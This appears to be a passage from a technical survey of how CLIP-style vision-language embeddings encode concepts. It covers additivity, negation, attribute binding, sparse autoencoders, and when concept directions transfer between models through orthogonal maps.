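The "green house" entry is irregular because the phrase also suggests a building for plants. The average of all four entries is $u_0 = (0, 0.25, 0.2)$. The two green entries average (0, -0.5, 0.4), and subtracting $u_0$ gives $u_{\text{green}} = (0, -0.75, 0.2)$. The same calculation gives $u_{\text{house}} = (-1, 0.25, 0.2)$. Adding the three vectors approximates "green house" as (-1, -0.25, 0.6). This approximation is greener and less like a greenhouse than the true entry.

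The shift from red to green is (0, -2, 0) for cars and (0, -1, 0.8) for houses. These shifts have a cosine of 0.78, and they would be identical if the grid were exactly additive. Their average is (0, -1.5, 0.4), which equals $u_{\text{green}} - u_{\text{red}}$. In any grid where every attribute occurs once with every object, the difference of means is likewise a difference between ideal words. If the green anchors were all houses and the red ones all cars, the direction would also include the difference between houses and cars.

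Trager and colleagues also worked out when an embedding can be exactly additive. In CLIP's probability model, an image embedding $v$ gives the odds of "red car" against "green car" as

$$\log \frac{p(\text{red car} \mid v)}{p(\text{green car} \mid v)} = \frac{(t_{\text{red car}} - t_{\text{green car}}) \cdot v}{\tau}.$$

If the grid is additive, the difference on the right is $u_{\text{red}} - u_{\text{green}}$, so the odds of red against green are the same for every object, whether a car or a house. Trager and colleagues also proved the converse, provided that image embeddings span the whole space. Exact additivity therefore requires the model's probabilities for attribute and object to be independent for every image. This is reasonable for a photo of a single red car, but it fails for a red car in front of a green house, where the right colour depends on the object.

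### How additive the text encoder is

Trager and colleagues measured how closely ideal words approximate embeddings from the text encoder of CLIP ViT-L/14. On MIT-States, a dataset of photographs each labelled with one of 115 adjectives and one of 245 nouns, the average distance between an embedding and its ideal-word approximation was 0.23, compared with 0.78 between two embeddings in the grid. On UT Zappos, a dataset of shoes, these distances were 0.16 and 0.58. Averaging the embeddings of separate prompts for the adjective and the noun gave a much worse approximation, with average distances of 0.43 on MIT-States and 0.51 on UT Zappos.

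How well this fits depends on whether the reported numbers are squared or plain distances. Trager and colleagues describe them as squared, which would mean that ideal words account for a little over 40% of the variation among embeddings. However, for an untrained encoder on the shoe labels, they report an error of 0.10 for the approximation and an average of 0.14 between pairs. The squared error of a best fit cannot exceed about half the average squared distance between pairs, which would be 0.07 here, so 0.10 is too large. If the figures are plain distances instead, the share is a little over 80%. Under either reading, much but not all of the variation is additive.

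Part of this additivity comes from the prompts' shared wording rather than their meaning. Embeddings of prompts that shared words formed regular grids even in an untrained encoder. When the words differed throughout, as with "king", "queen", "man", "woman", "boy" and "girl", or with countries and their capitals, only the trained encoder showed the pattern. These cases are better evidence that CLIP has learned a shift in meaning, though Trager and colleagues judged them by eye from three-dimensional plots.

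A simpler test measures how closely a phrase's embedding matches the sum of its parts' embeddings. Zaazou and Thomas (2026), in *Birds of a Feather Flock Together*, tested 5,000 pairs of words such as "bird" and "swamp". They embedded "a photo of a bird", "a photo of a swamp" and "a photo of a bird, swamp", then computed the cosine between the third embedding and the sum of the first two. For comparison, they used Word2Vec, an older method that assigns each word one fixed vector, and BERT, a language model that adjusts each word's vector to its context. They gave these two models the words without "a photo of a".

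The last column of the table shows why a high cosine can be misleading. If the two single-word texts have cosine $c$ with each other, and a third text also has cosine $c$ with each of them, then the third text has cosine $c\sqrt{2/(1+c)}$ with their sum, even if it is unrelated to either word.

| Text encoder | Cosine between the two words | Cosine between phrase and sum | Value expected for an unrelated text |
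|---|---|---|---|
| Word2Vec | 0.03 | 0.99 | 0.04 |
| CLIP ViT-B/16 | 0.61 | 0.90 | 0.68 |
| CLIP ViT-L/14 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.72 |
| CLIP ConvNeXt | 0.70 | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-B/16 | 0.71 | 0.93 | 0.77 |
| SigLIP 2 ViT-L/16 | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.80 |
| BERT | 0.66 | 0.79 | 0.72 |

Zaazou and Thomas conclude that CLIP and SigLIP 2, a newer Google model of the same kind, nearly match Word2Vec. The baseline weakens that conclusion. The CLIP encoders cover 50% to 70% of the distance from the baseline to a perfect score of 1, whereas BERT and the larger SigLIP 2 model cover only about a quarter. CLIP is clearly more additive than BERT, but the larger SigLIP 2 model may not be. Word2Vec's score is weak evidence because the model has no vectors for whole phrases, so they have to be built from its word vectors. The test is also easy, because a phrase like "bird, swamp" is a list and has no grammar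 that could be lost by adding the words' vectors.

In *Interpreting CLIP with Sparse Linear Concept Embeddings (SpLiCE)*, Bhalla, Oesterling and colleagues (2024) joined two COCO captions into one text and found the weighted sum of the captions' separate embeddings that was closest to the joint embedding. The best weights averaged 0.59 for the first caption and 0.47 for the second, and the cosine similarity between the sum and the joint embedding was 0.88. For images, they placed two pictures in opposite corners of a blank canvas. The weights were again near a half, but the cosine similarity was only about 0.76. Zaazou and Thomas got somewhat higher values, 0.79 to 0.82, when they pasted objects onto backgrounds and compared CLIP's embedding of the composite with the sum of the embeddings of the two parts. Image networks trained on ImageNet labels scored 0.63 to 0.75. Both CLIP encoders therefore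 keep a good deal of each part's embedding when the parts appear together, though the image encoder seems to do so less faithfully.

Ideal words reduce the 28,175 possible adjective-noun pairs in MIT-States to 360 vectors, one for each adjective and noun. In Trager and colleagues' tests, ideal words gave the right pair for 11.5% of the images, compared with 7.7% for embeddings of the full phrases. On the shoe images, ideal words were slightly less accurate, at 10.8% against 12.4%. Averaging over many contexts apparently removes some quirks of individual phrases along with some useful detail. For steering and scoring, the main benefit is that a direction estimated from phrases about kitchens and streets has some chance of working for a beach scene.

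### From text directions to images

A text direction is only useful for scoring images if images with the concept lie further along it than images without. CLIP's ordinary way of classifying images already tests this. Given an image embedding $x$ and two labels $A$ and $B$, CLIP chooses $A$ when $x \cdot t_A > x \cdot t_B$, which is the same as

$$x \cdot (t_A - t_B) > 0 .$$

The vector $t_A - t_B$ is a difference of means with one anchor on each side. Its accuracy on a two-way choice measures how well a text direction sorts images when the cut-off is zero.

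Accuracy varies with the concept. On CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits, Bhalla and colleagues report that CLIP classified gender correctly for 98% of the images and glasses for 91%. Trager and colleagues classified hair as dark or blond with an average accuracy of 87.6%, but only 72.8% in the worst of the four groups formed by hair colour and gender. They then combined each hair prompt with several phrases for men and several for women and averaged the embeddings. Accuracy in the worst group rose to 83.9%, while the average fell to 85.5%. The direction from a single pair of prompts had depended on gender, and averaging over the gendered phrases removed much of that dependence.

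Trager and colleagues also found that a difference between image embeddings can work when added to a text embedding. In their retrieval test, a user has five photos of a particular shirt and wants a picture of someone wearing it on a couch. They started from the embedding of "A person wearing a shirt sitting on a couch", subtracted the mean embedding of shirt images in general, and added the mean embedding of the five photos. This scored 37.0, where 100 would mean that the right picture always came first. Without the subtraction, the score fell to 22.1. The subtraction cancels the average image embedding, which doesn't belong in a text embedding. The remaining difference between this shirt and other shirts evidently has a similar meaning among text embeddings.

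Broad categories and clothing are favourable cases, though. Schrodi and colleagues compared class neighbours and found that the order of the same pairs often differed between CLIP's texts and images, which suggests that finer distinctions won't always carry over.

### What sparse autoencoders find

The tests so far started from concepts that a person had named. A sparse autoencoder instead learns its own set of directions from a large sample of embeddings. For an embedding $v$, it computes

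$$z = \Pi(Wv + b), \qquad v \approx \sum_k z_k d_k ,$$

where $\Pi$ sets all but the largest values to zero. Each $d_k$ is a learned concept and $z_k$ is its activation. If embeddings really are sums of concepts, a few active ones should be enough to rebuild $v$.

Papadimitriou, Su and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting the Linear Structure of Vision-language Model Embedding Spaces*, trained such networks on 600,000 COCO embeddings from each of CLIP, SigLIP, SigLIP 2 and AIMv2. The first three models have paired encoders, while AIMv2 generates its output step by step. In all four, most concepts responded almost exclusively to images or almost exclusively to texts. The concepts that contributed most to the embeddings were the most specific to one type of input.

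A concept's direction can work for both images and text even if the concept activates for only one of them. Many of the concept directions were nearly at right angles to the difference between images and texts, and Papadimitriou and colleagues explain the one-sided activation by the step that discards small values. In an invented example, a "surfboard" direction has an inner product of 0.28 with surfboard images and 0.22 with surfboard captions. Without a surfboard, the values are 0.10 and 0.04. If the cut-off is 0.25, only images activate the concept, but the direction works for both because adding a surfboard raises the inner product by 0.18 in each case.

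The learned concepts also pair up across images and texts. Papadimitriou and colleagues gave each pair a bridge score, which multiplies how strongly the two concepts activate together on matching images and captions by the cosine between their directions. For instance, an image concept for surfboards scored high with a cluster of related text concepts. This is encouraging for text directions, but it is less direct evidence than a classification test, because the score is higher for pairs that already point in similar directions. Two paired directions with a cosine well below 1 would still sort some images differently.

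Some learned concepts may also not be real features of the space. When Papadimitriou and colleagues trained five sparse autoencoders on the same SigLIP 2 embeddings with different random seeds, the average similarity between matched concepts was only 0.16. The 512 most active of the 4,096 concepts averaged 0.92 and accounted for about 99% of total activation. Common concepts such as "red" or "two women" therefore recur across runs, while rare ones such as "yaks" often don't, even if they make sense.

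### Writing an image as a list of words

SpLiCE, the method in Bhalla and colleagues' paper, fixes the directions in advance by taking them from words. Its vocabulary contains the 10,000 most common single words and 5,000 most common two-word phrases in the captions of LAION-400M, a large training set, after the removal of near-duplicates. Bhalla and colleagues mean-center images and words separately and scale the results to length one, which brings the two close enough together to compare. They then solve

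$$\min_{w \ge 0} \; \lVert Cw - x \rVert^2 + 2\lambda \sum_k w_k ,$$

where the columns of $C$ are the word vectors, $x$ is the image and $w_k$ is the weight of word $k$. The second term penalises weights, so most become zero. In their experiments an image typically kept between 5 and 20 words.

Replacing an image's embedding with a weighted sum of word vectors preserved much of CLIP's classification accuracy. Bhalla and colleagues also tested whether they could remove a single concept. Setting the weights for "glasses" and "eyewear" to zero reduced the accuracy for glasses from 88% to 69%, but the accuracy for gender only from 97% to 96%. This is good evidence that, at least for glasses, the text vectors correspond to something specific to that concept in the images.

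The rebuilt embeddings still weren't very close to the originals, and by cosine similarity the vocabulary often did no better than 15,000 random vectors. Bhalla and colleagues attribute this to non-semantic information in CLIP's image embeddings. The mismatch between how texts and images vary could also contribute. A list of words therefore captures much of what is needed to name an image's content, but it doesn't fully describe the embedding.

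SpLiCE allows only positive weights, partly because negative ones are hard to interpret. Some concepts, such as "tiger", have no opposite. Bhalla and colleagues also found that antonyms are not negatives of each other in CLIP's space, so moving away from "day" doesn't lead to "night". A direction that separates day from night therefore needs anchors for both.

### Words with two senses

"Crane" can mean a bird or a machine, but CLIP gives a prompt containing only this word a single embedding. CLIP's training would favour an embedding that is fairly similar to those of both kinds of picture. If the embeddings of the two senses were at right angles after mean-centering, a point halfway between them would have a cosine of 0.71 with each. A direction built from such ambiguous anchors would point partly towards birds and partly towards building sites.

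The text encoder reads the whole prompt, so context can resolve the ambiguity of a word like "crane". But an additive approximation gives "crane" the same vector whether the prompt mentions a lake or a building site. The meaning of that vector depends on the contexts used to compute it, as Trager and colleagues showed with "green house". They computed ideal words from the token states of Stable Diffusion 2.1's text encoder, using five colours and four objects. With the ordinary prompt, "house" influenced the meaning of "green". With $u_0 + u_{\text{green}} + u_{\text{house}}$, the generator drew houses that were green in colour. When they computed "green" from its combination with "house" alone and increased its weight, the pictures became more like greenhouses.

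Additivity was also measurably weaker for grids containing idioms such as "cold shoulder" and "big apple". An anchor that specifies the sense, such as "a crane, a large wading bird", avoids this problem better than averaging over mixed contexts, which only mixes the senses.

### Negation

An additive text encoder handles "no people" badly. Suppose the embedding of "a beach with no people" were exactly the sum of vectors for "beach", "people" and "no". The text would stay close to pictures of people, because it contains the word. A direction would fare even worse. Subtracting this embedding from that of "a beach with people" gives

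$$(u_{\text{beach}} + u_{\text{people}}) - (u_{\text{beach}} + u_{\text{people}} + u_{\text{no}}) = -u_{\text{no}} .$$

If CLIP's text embeddings were perfectly additive, subtracting "a beach with no people" from "a beach with people" would cancel the people, because both captions mention them. The result would be the same direction as for "dogs" and "no dogs". The embeddings aren't perfectly additive, so some information about people may remain, but "an empty beach" is a safer caption to subtract than "a beach with no people".

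Kang, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Is CLIP ideal?*, tested several models on NegBench, where a model must choose the caption that correctly states what an image does and doesn't contain. Guessing would give 25%. Two CLIP models scored 38% to 42%, SigLIP 26% to 30%, and CoCa and BLIP about 21%. NegCLIP, a version of CLIP fine-tuned on deliberately difficult wrong captions, scored lower than CLIP, at 31% and 27% on the two parts of the test. CLIP therefore extracts some information from negated captions, but far too little for a user to rely on it to interpret the word "no" correctly.

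### Binding attributes to objects

"A red cube and a blue sphere" and "a blue cube and a red sphere" contain the same words. An encoder that only adds up the parts of a caption gives both the same embedding, so no direction can separate them. On such a test with computer-generated shapes, Kang and colleagues found that two CLIP models scored 22% and 20%, below the 25% expected from guessing. On two other tests of attributes, where guessing gives 50%, the models scored between 61% and 71%. CLIP embeddings therefore seem to carry a little information about which attributes belong to which object, unless the models did better on those tests because some captions were more plausible than others.

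Kang and colleagues argue that the failure follows from the geometry and that training cannot remove it. They list four requirements for an ideal space: it should match images to the objects they contain, bind attributes to the right objects, represent spatial relations, and represent negation. In the abstract, they claim that no CLIP-like space can satisfy any two of these at once. In the main text, they argue only that a space that matches images to their objects cannot meet any of the other three requirements.

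The argument for binding starts with images of single objects, whose embeddings are $x_1,\dots,x_M$. An image $y$ that contains objects 1 and 2 should be close to $x_1$ and $x_2$ and far from the rest. Kang and colleagues turn this into a quantity to maximise:

$$y \cdot x_1 + y \cdot x_2 - \sum_{j=3}^{M} y \cdot x_j = y \cdot \Big(2x_1 + 2x_2 - \sum_{j=1}^{M} x_j\Big).$$

They assume that the embeddings of all objects add up to approximately zero. The best $y$ then points along $x_1 + x_2$. Next they assume that colouring an object adds a small multiple of the colour's text embedding, so that a red cube lies at $(1-\delta)\,x_{\text{cube}} + p\,t_{\text{red}}$. They choose colours that are equally similar to both objects, which makes the multiple $p$ the same for a cube and a sphere, with another multiple $q$ for blue. An image of a red cube and a blue sphere then points along

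$$(1-\delta)(x_{\text{cube}} + x_{\text{sphere}}) + p\,t_{\text{red}} + q\,t_{\text{blue}} .$$

Swapping the colours gives exactly the same sum, so the two images have the same embedding and the space cannot represent binding.

For negation, Kang and colleagues argue that the requirements force "not $x$" to be the exact opposite of "$x$", so that $t(\neg x) = -t(x)$. They also require two negated texts to be more alike than the same texts without negation, because "not a cat" and "not a bus" are both true of a dog. But the two minus signs cancel:

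$$t(\neg x) \cdot t(\neg y) = (-t(x)) \cdot (-t(y)) = t(x) \cdot t(y) .$$

The negated texts are exactly as similar as the originals, which contradicts the requirement. A separate argument leads to a similar conflict between representing an object's location and representing its relation to another object.

The proof depends heavily on its assumptions. It assumes that embeddings add up to zero, but CLIP's do not because of the cone effect. It also covers only a small set of mutually exclusive objects, no more than the space has dimensions, which excludes words with two senses. The most important step replaces the requirements with a quantity to maximise. The requirements are mild. An image of a cube and a sphere must be closer to "cube" than to "cone", and swapping the objects' colours must change the embedding. A space could meet both by adding to the sum a small component that depends on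 which colour belongs to which object. Kang and colleagues argue that their result survives random noise in the colour shift, but this component would be systematic. Their argument therefore explains why a space optimised for recognising objects may not represent binding, but it does not prove that every CLIP-like space must fail to.

Their remedy replaces the single vector with a grid of cosines between every text token and every image patch. They keep CLIP's encoders frozen and train a small network to recognise patterns in the grid. Trained on COCO images, the network raised the score on the coloured shapes from 20% to 40% and on the two parts of NegBench from 42% and 38% to 49% each. But each grid requires a particular pair of text and image, so the method has no counterpart to $v \cdot d$ for scoring an image on its own, and no embedding to add a direction to.

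## Why directions in a fixed encoder are stable

A concept direction can be stable in four senses:

- The same phrase always gives the same vector.
- The direction keeps its meaning when the rest of the text or picture changes.
- Other anchors for the same concept give nearly the same direction.
- An independently trained encoder has a matching direction.

Freezing the encoder guarantees only that the same phrase gives the same vector, apart from small rounding differences between machines. If the phrases are badly chosen, the resulting error is also the same every time. Stability across contexts depends on how additive the embeddings are, and stability across anchors depends on the number of anchors and how they vary.

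A match between independently trained encoders is less obvious, because CLIP's loss doesn't fix the axes of the space. Let $Q$ be an orthogonal matrix, meaning that $Q^\top Q = I$, so that multiplying by $Q$ rotates or reflects vectors without changing their lengths. For an image embedding $x$ and a text embedding $t$,

$$(Qx)\cdot(Qt) = x^\top Q^\top Q\, t = x \cdot t .$$

Applying the same orthogonal matrix $Q$ to every embedding leaves all cosines unchanged, so the loss stays the same. This is why separate training runs end up with unrelated axes. A direction can still carry over between two models if their spaces differ by little more than such a transformation.

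### What the ideal score measures

For image $i$ and text $j$, let

$$r_{ij} = \frac{p(i,j)}{p(i)\,p(j)} .$$

This ratio compares how often the two occur as a pair in the training data with how often they would if images and texts were paired at random. Its logarithm is the pointwise mutual information. Suppose one kind of photo makes up 1 in 1,000 images and one caption makes up 1 in 2,000 texts. By chance, they would appear together in 1 of 2 million pairs. If they appear together in 1 of 10,000 pairs, the ratio is 200 and its logarithm is 5.3. If they appear together in 1 of 20 million, the ratio is 0.1 and its logarithm is -2.3.

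Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, prove that the best possible score under CLIP's loss is this logarithm plus a constant. They build on earlier proofs of parts of the result. The argument starts with one image and $N$ captions, of which one belongs to the image and the others are random draws. If caption $j$ is the right one, the probability of drawing this set of captions is $p(j \mid i)$ times the product of $p(k)$ for all the others. Dividing by the product of $p(k)$ for all $N$ captions leaves $p(j \mid i)/p(j)$, which is $r_{ij}$. By Bayes' rule, the probability that caption $j$ is the right one is therefore

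$$\frac{r_{ij}}{\sum_k r_{ik}} .$$

CLIP's own probability has the same form, with $e^{x_i \cdot t_j/\tau}$ in place of $r_{ij}$. The expected loss is lowest when the two probabilities agree, which requires

$$\frac{x_i \cdot t_j}{\tau} = \log r_{ij} + c_i .$$

The term $c_i$ can differ between images, because adding the same amount to every caption's score for one image doesn't change the probabilities. The other half of the loss, which matches a caption to its image, requires scores to equal $\log r_{ij} + e_j$, where $e_j$ can differ only between texts. Both conditions hold only if $c_i = e_j$ for every pair, so all the $c_i$ and $e_j$ are the same constant.

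For a direction between two texts $A$ and $B$, the constant cancels:

$$\frac{x_i \cdot (t_A - t_B)}{\tau} = \log \frac{r_{iA}}{r_{iB}} = \log \frac{p(i \mid A)}{p(i \mid B)} .$$

In an ideal CLIP model, a text direction thus ranks images by how much more likely they are to accompany text $A$ than text $B$ in the training data. The cosines for the two texts would differ by 0.076 with the example's ratios of 200 and 0.1 and CLIP's final temperature of 0.01.

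### When different datasets give the same score

Two ideal models trained on the same data have the same scores up to a constant. Real models usually learn from different datasets. Gupta and colleagues treat each dataset as a selection from one underlying distribution of image-text pairs. Dataset $a$ includes a pair with a weight $u_a(i)\,v_a(j)$, where $u_a$ depends only on the image and $v_a$ only on the text. They show that

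$$\log r^{(a)}_{ij} = \log r^{*}_{ij} + \log Z_a - \log \mathbb{E}^*[v_a \mid i] - \log \mathbb{E}^*[u_a \mid j],$$

where the star marks the underlying distribution and $Z_a$ is a normalising constant. $\mathbb{E}^*[v_a \mid i]$ is the average text weight among all texts that accompany image $i$. Their theorem assumes that this average is the same for every image, and that the average image weight is the same for every text. The last three terms are then constants, so models trained on different selections have the same ideal scores up to a constant.

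Practical curation is unlikely to meet this condition. A filter that removes violent captions discards a larger share of the captions paired with violent photos, which lowers the average text weight for those photos. The limit of 20,000 pairs per query that Radford and colleagues set for CLIP's training data also gives relatively more weight to images of uncommon subjects.

Text directions can tolerate this kind of violation. Subtracting the formula for text $B$ from the formula for text $A$ gives

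$$\log \frac{r^{(a)}_{iA}}{r^{(a)}_{iB}} = \log \frac{r^{*}_{iA}}{r^{*}_{iB}} - \log \frac{\mathbb{E}^*[u_a \mid A]}{\mathbb{E}^*[u_a \mid B]} .$$

The image term cancels, and the last term is the same for every image. Separate filters for images and texts can therefore change the correct cut-off, but they don't change how an ideal model ranks images along the direction.

A filter that judges the image and the text together is a bigger problem, because its weight is not a product of $u_a$ and $v_a$. LAION-400M, the training set of one of the models that Gupta and colleagues tested, was filtered this way using CLIP. A CLIP model trained on it is therefore not fully independent of OpenAI's, even though the two share no weights.

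### From equal scores to a linear map

Roeder, Metz and Kingma (2020), in *On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations*, studied a broad family of models that, like CLIP, turn inner products into probabilities. Suppose that two such models with $M$-dimensional embeddings give the same probabilities everywhere. A tilde marks the second model, and the embeddings absorb the temperature. Equal probabilities mean equal log-odds between any two texts, so

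$$\tilde x_i \cdot (\tilde t_A - \tilde t_B) = x_i \cdot (t_A - t_B) .$$

This already means that both models rank all images identically along the difference between any two texts. To find the map between the two spaces, Roeder and colleagues choose $M$ pairs of texts whose differences are linearly independent in both models. They call this the diversity condition. With the differences as columns of the matrices $L$ and $\tilde L$,

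$$\tilde L^\top \tilde x_i = L^\top x_i, \qquad \text{so} \qquad \tilde x_i = (\tilde L^\top)^{-1} L^\top x_i = A x_i .$$

The matrix $A$ is the same for every image. A similar argument gives an invertible matrix $B$ for the texts, but the theorem doesn't imply that $A$ and $B$ are equal.

Gupta and colleagues show how the two are related. They fix a set of reference texts and a set of reference images, each with as many members as the space has dimensions. (If the models' dimensions differ, the texts follow the larger number and the images the smaller.) The two models must agree exactly on the cosine between every image and each reference text, and between every text and each reference image. The reference texts must also be linearly independent in the second model, and the reference images in the first. If both spaces have the same number of dimensions, then

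$$\tilde x = A x, \qquad \tilde t = A^{-\top} t ,$$

where $A^{-\top}$ is the inverse of $A$, transposed. Suppose $A$ doubles the first coordinate of every image. The texts' first coordinate must then halve. An image at (0.6, 0.8) and a text at (0.8, 0.6) have inner product 0.96. After the change they are at (1.2, 0.8) and (0.4, 0.6), and their inner product is still 0.96.

The theorem requires the two models' scores to agree exactly, while the argument from pointwise mutual information allows them to differ by a constant. That constant doesn't affect text directions if the temperatures are equal. Suppose $\tilde x_i = A x_i$, and every cosine in the first model exceeds its counterpart in the second by $\Delta$. Then $x_i \cdot (t_j - A^\top \tilde t_j) = \Delta$ for every image. If the image embeddings span the space, only one vector can satisfy this, so $t_j - A^\top \tilde t_j$ is the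 same for every text and cancels when we subtract one text embedding from another.

### From a linear map to a rotation

In the example with doubled coordinates, the new vectors have lengths 1.44 and 0.72. CLIP doesn't allow this, because it scales every embedding to length one. But this restriction applies only to embeddings that occur, so it rules out stretching only if the image embeddings point in enough different directions. In two dimensions, stretching one axis and shrinking the other turns the unit circle into an ellipse that crosses the circle at two pairs of opposite points. If all embeddings lay on two lines through the origin, a suitable stretch could move them to these crossing points and keep their length at one. A third line would usually prevent this.

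In $d$ dimensions, the condition is that the matrices $x_i x_i^\top$ span all symmetric $d \times d$ matrices. Gupta and colleagues prove that $A$ is then orthogonal. An orthogonal matrix equals its own inverse transpose, so the same $Q$ maps both images and texts:

$$\tilde x = Qx, \qquad \tilde t = Qt .$$

The condition requires at least $d(d+1)/2$ images, or 131,328 for a 512-dimensional model. Gupta and colleagues describe their reference set as small, but this is true only of the images and texts on which the cosines must agree. Making the map orthogonal requires a much larger and more varied set of images.

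They also prove a version for models that agree only approximately. If the cosines with the reference texts differ by at most $\varepsilon$, a linear map exists whose error for any image is at most $\varepsilon\sqrt{d}/\sigma$, where $\sigma$ is the smallest singular value of the matrix of reference texts. The bound is loose when $\sigma$ is small, which happens when some texts are nearly linear combinations of others, as is likely for texts in a cone. With $d = 512$, $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and a hypothetical $\sigma$ of 0.1, the bound is 2.3, which would guarantee nothing useful because two points on the unit sphere are at most 2 apart. The result shows that an approximate linear map can still exist when models disagree slightly, but not that the map is accurate for real models.

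In *Identifiable Contrastive Learning with Automatic Feature Importance Discovery*, Zhang, Wang and Wang (2023) build on a known result for the spectral contrastive loss, which is related to CLIP's loss. If the network is flexible enough to produce any features, the best solution is unique up to multiplication by an orthogonal matrix. Zhang and colleagues remove this ambiguity by giving each coordinate a learned weight and requiring the coordinates to be uncorrelated. If the leading singular values of the data's similarity matrix are all different, training then determines each coordinate except for its sign. Ordinary CLIP models have no such constraint, so the coordinates of two models need not match even if the models represent the same concepts.

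### A map fitted on images also aligns texts

Gupta and colleagues tested the prediction on three pairs of models: OpenAI's CLIP ViT-B/32 with the same architecture trained on LAION-400M, CLIP ViT-L/14 with SigLIP, and CLIP ViT-L/14 with FLAVA, an image-text model from Meta. They used five image classification datasets. Their main example was Oxford-IIIT Pets, which covers 37 breeds of cat and dog. The texts were class names in templates such as "a photo of a beagle, a type of pet".

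They embedded the same training images with both models, subtracted each model's mean image embedding, and placed the results in matrices $X$ and $\tilde X$. They then solved

$$\hat Q = \arg\min_{Q^\top Q = I} \lVert \tilde X - QX \rVert^2 ,$$

which has an exact solution. If $\tilde X X^\top = U\Sigma V^\top$ is the singular value decomposition, then $\hat Q = UV^\top$ for spaces of equal dimension. To move an embedding into the second model's space, they subtract the first model's mean, apply $\hat Q$ and add the second model's mean:

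$$x \mapsto \hat Q(x - m_I) + \tilde m_I, \qquad t \mapsto \hat Q(t - m_T) + \tilde m_T .$$

They fitted $\hat Q$ without any texts, but the shift for texts uses both models' mean text embeddings.

On Pets, the average cosine between a moved image embedding and the second model's embedding of the same image rose from near 0 to about 0.8–0.9. The cosine between matching texts also rose sharply. Some of each gain comes from adding the second model's mean rather than from the rotation. If the mean had squared length 0.6 in both models, even a random rotation would give an average cosine of about 0.6. Only the remainders left after subtracting the mean distinguish one image from another, and they would have squared length 0.4. An average cosine of 0.85 would then mean that the remainders contribute an inner product of 0.25, so the cosine between them would be about $0.25/0.4 = 0.63$.

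Retrieval is better evidence than cosine similarity, because adding the same vector to every embedding can't match each one to its class. A retrieval was correct if the moved text embedding was closest to the second model's text embedding for the same class. On Pets, retrieval accuracy rose from near chance (1 in 37) to nearly perfect. Moved images could also still be classified accurately using moved texts. Omitting the mean shift lowered the cosines but barely changed retrieval or classification.

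Several further tests suggest that $\hat Q$ reflects more than the images it was fitted to:

- For CLIP and FLAVA, images from 10 to 15 of the 37 Pets classes were enough. Adding more classes barely improved accuracy on the classes left out.
- A map fitted on Pets also aligned texts for Caltech-101, a dataset of 100 kinds of object, and the reverse. Gupta and colleagues kept $\hat Q$ and recomputed only the means.
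- Moving embeddings from model A to B and then to C gave nearly the same accuracy as moving them directly from A to C.
- Fitting on texts instead of images also worked, but it aligned the images less closely.

Replacing $\hat Q$ with either an unrestricted linear map or a small neural network gave higher cosines between images, but worked worse on texts and reduced classification accuracy. The theory explains part of this for the linear map. If $A$ maps the images, the correct map for the texts is $A^{-\top}$, so applying $A$ to both is wrong unless $A$ is orthogonal.

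The experiments don't meet the conditions of the theorem. Pets has 7,349 images and 37 class names, while the theorem requires at least 131,328 images and 512 reference texts for a pair of 512-dimensional models. Even CIFAR-100, with 60,000 images, is too small. The theorem explains why one map could work for both images and texts, but the evidence that one map works for both comes from retrieval and classification results.

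### Carrying a direction to another model

If text embeddings in one model map to those in another by $t \mapsto \hat Qt$ plus a fixed shift, a direction $v$ computed as a difference of means becomes $\hat Qv$, because the shift cancels. Scores for images mapped into the second model's space all change by the same amount, $\tilde m_I \cdot \hat Qv - m_I \cdot v$, so the cut-off shifts by that amount and the ranking stays the same.

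When there are only a few anchor phrases, embedding them again with the second model and computing a new direction $\tilde v$ is simpler than mapping the old one. The map $\hat Q$ is more useful when the phrases are no longer available, or when the direction came from images or a sparse autoencoder. Comparing $\hat Qv$ with $\tilde v$ also provides a check. A cosine of 0.8 between them means they are 37 degrees apart. If images varied equally in all directions, their scores along the two directions would correlate at 0.8, so many pairs of similar images would swap order when ranked by score.

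Gupta and colleagues also mapped between models of different sizes, from the 512 dimensions of CLIP ViT-B/32 into the 768 of ViT-L/14, and classification accuracy stayed high. A direction from the smaller model keeps its full length in the larger space. But a direction mapped from the larger model to the smaller one loses any part that lies outside the 512 dimensions of the larger space that the map covers.

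The theory and the experiments both concern pooled embeddings, so they give no reason to expect that $\hat Q$ will map a shift in Stable Diffusion's token states to another text encoder. The test texts were also mostly names of visible things, such as breeds, objects and textures, so abstract concepts such as "safe" may match less well.

### Why agreement doesn't prove meaning

Real CLIP models can only approximate the ideal score. Their cosines lie between -1 and 1, whereas the logarithm of $r_{ij}$ has no lower limit for pairs that rarely occur. This is probably a minor restriction, because at a temperature of 0.01 two scores can differ by up to 200. The number of dimensions is a tighter limit. The table of scores for any set of images and texts has rank at most $d+1$, as Gupta and colleagues note, while the ideal table for thousands of them could have a much higher rank. Each model must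 therefore leave out part of the ideal table, and two models may leave out different parts. Rare concepts seem most likely to be left out, because errors on them add little to the loss.

A larger problem is that even models that agreed perfectly would share any bias in their data. Suppose that photos of workers in high-visibility vests accompany "a safe building site" ten times as often as "a dangerous building site", regardless of how safe the site is. At a temperature of 0.01, an ideal model would give such photos a cosine 0.023 higher with the "safe" caption. Any other ideal model trained on data with the same bias would do the same, and $\hat Q$ would transfer the preference for vests along with the rest of the direction. Agreement between models is good evidence that a direction isn't an accident of one training run, but it doesn't show that the direction measures safety.

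Daunhawer, Bizeul and colleagues (2023), in *Identifiability Results for Multimodal Contrastive Learning*, studied how embeddings relate to the factors that produced the data. In their model, an image and its text share some factors exactly, which they call content. Other factors, called style, can change between the two, and each side also has independent factors of its own. Smooth, invertible processes turn these factors into the image and the text, and every style factor has some chance of changing. Daunhawer and colleagues prove that contrastive learning can then recover the content up to an invertible function:

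$$\hat c = h(c) .$$

This guarantee is too weak to justify a concept direction. The function $h$ can be curved, so a steady increase in one factor may not move the embedding in a straight line. It can also mix factors. If safety and high-visibility vests are both part of the content, the theorem guarantees that the embedding keeps information about both, but not that each has its own direction.

### Encoders retrained for safety

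Some researchers retrain CLIP to make it safer, which changes its vectors, so a direction found in the original encoder may fail. Safe-CLIP (2024) retrained CLIP on pairs of safe and harmful examples to weaken its harmful associations. *ShieldCLIP* (Poppi, Cappelletti and colleagues, 2026) refined this method with 195,000 groups of four items: a real photo, its caption, a version of the caption rewritten around a harmful concept, and an image generated from the rewritten caption.

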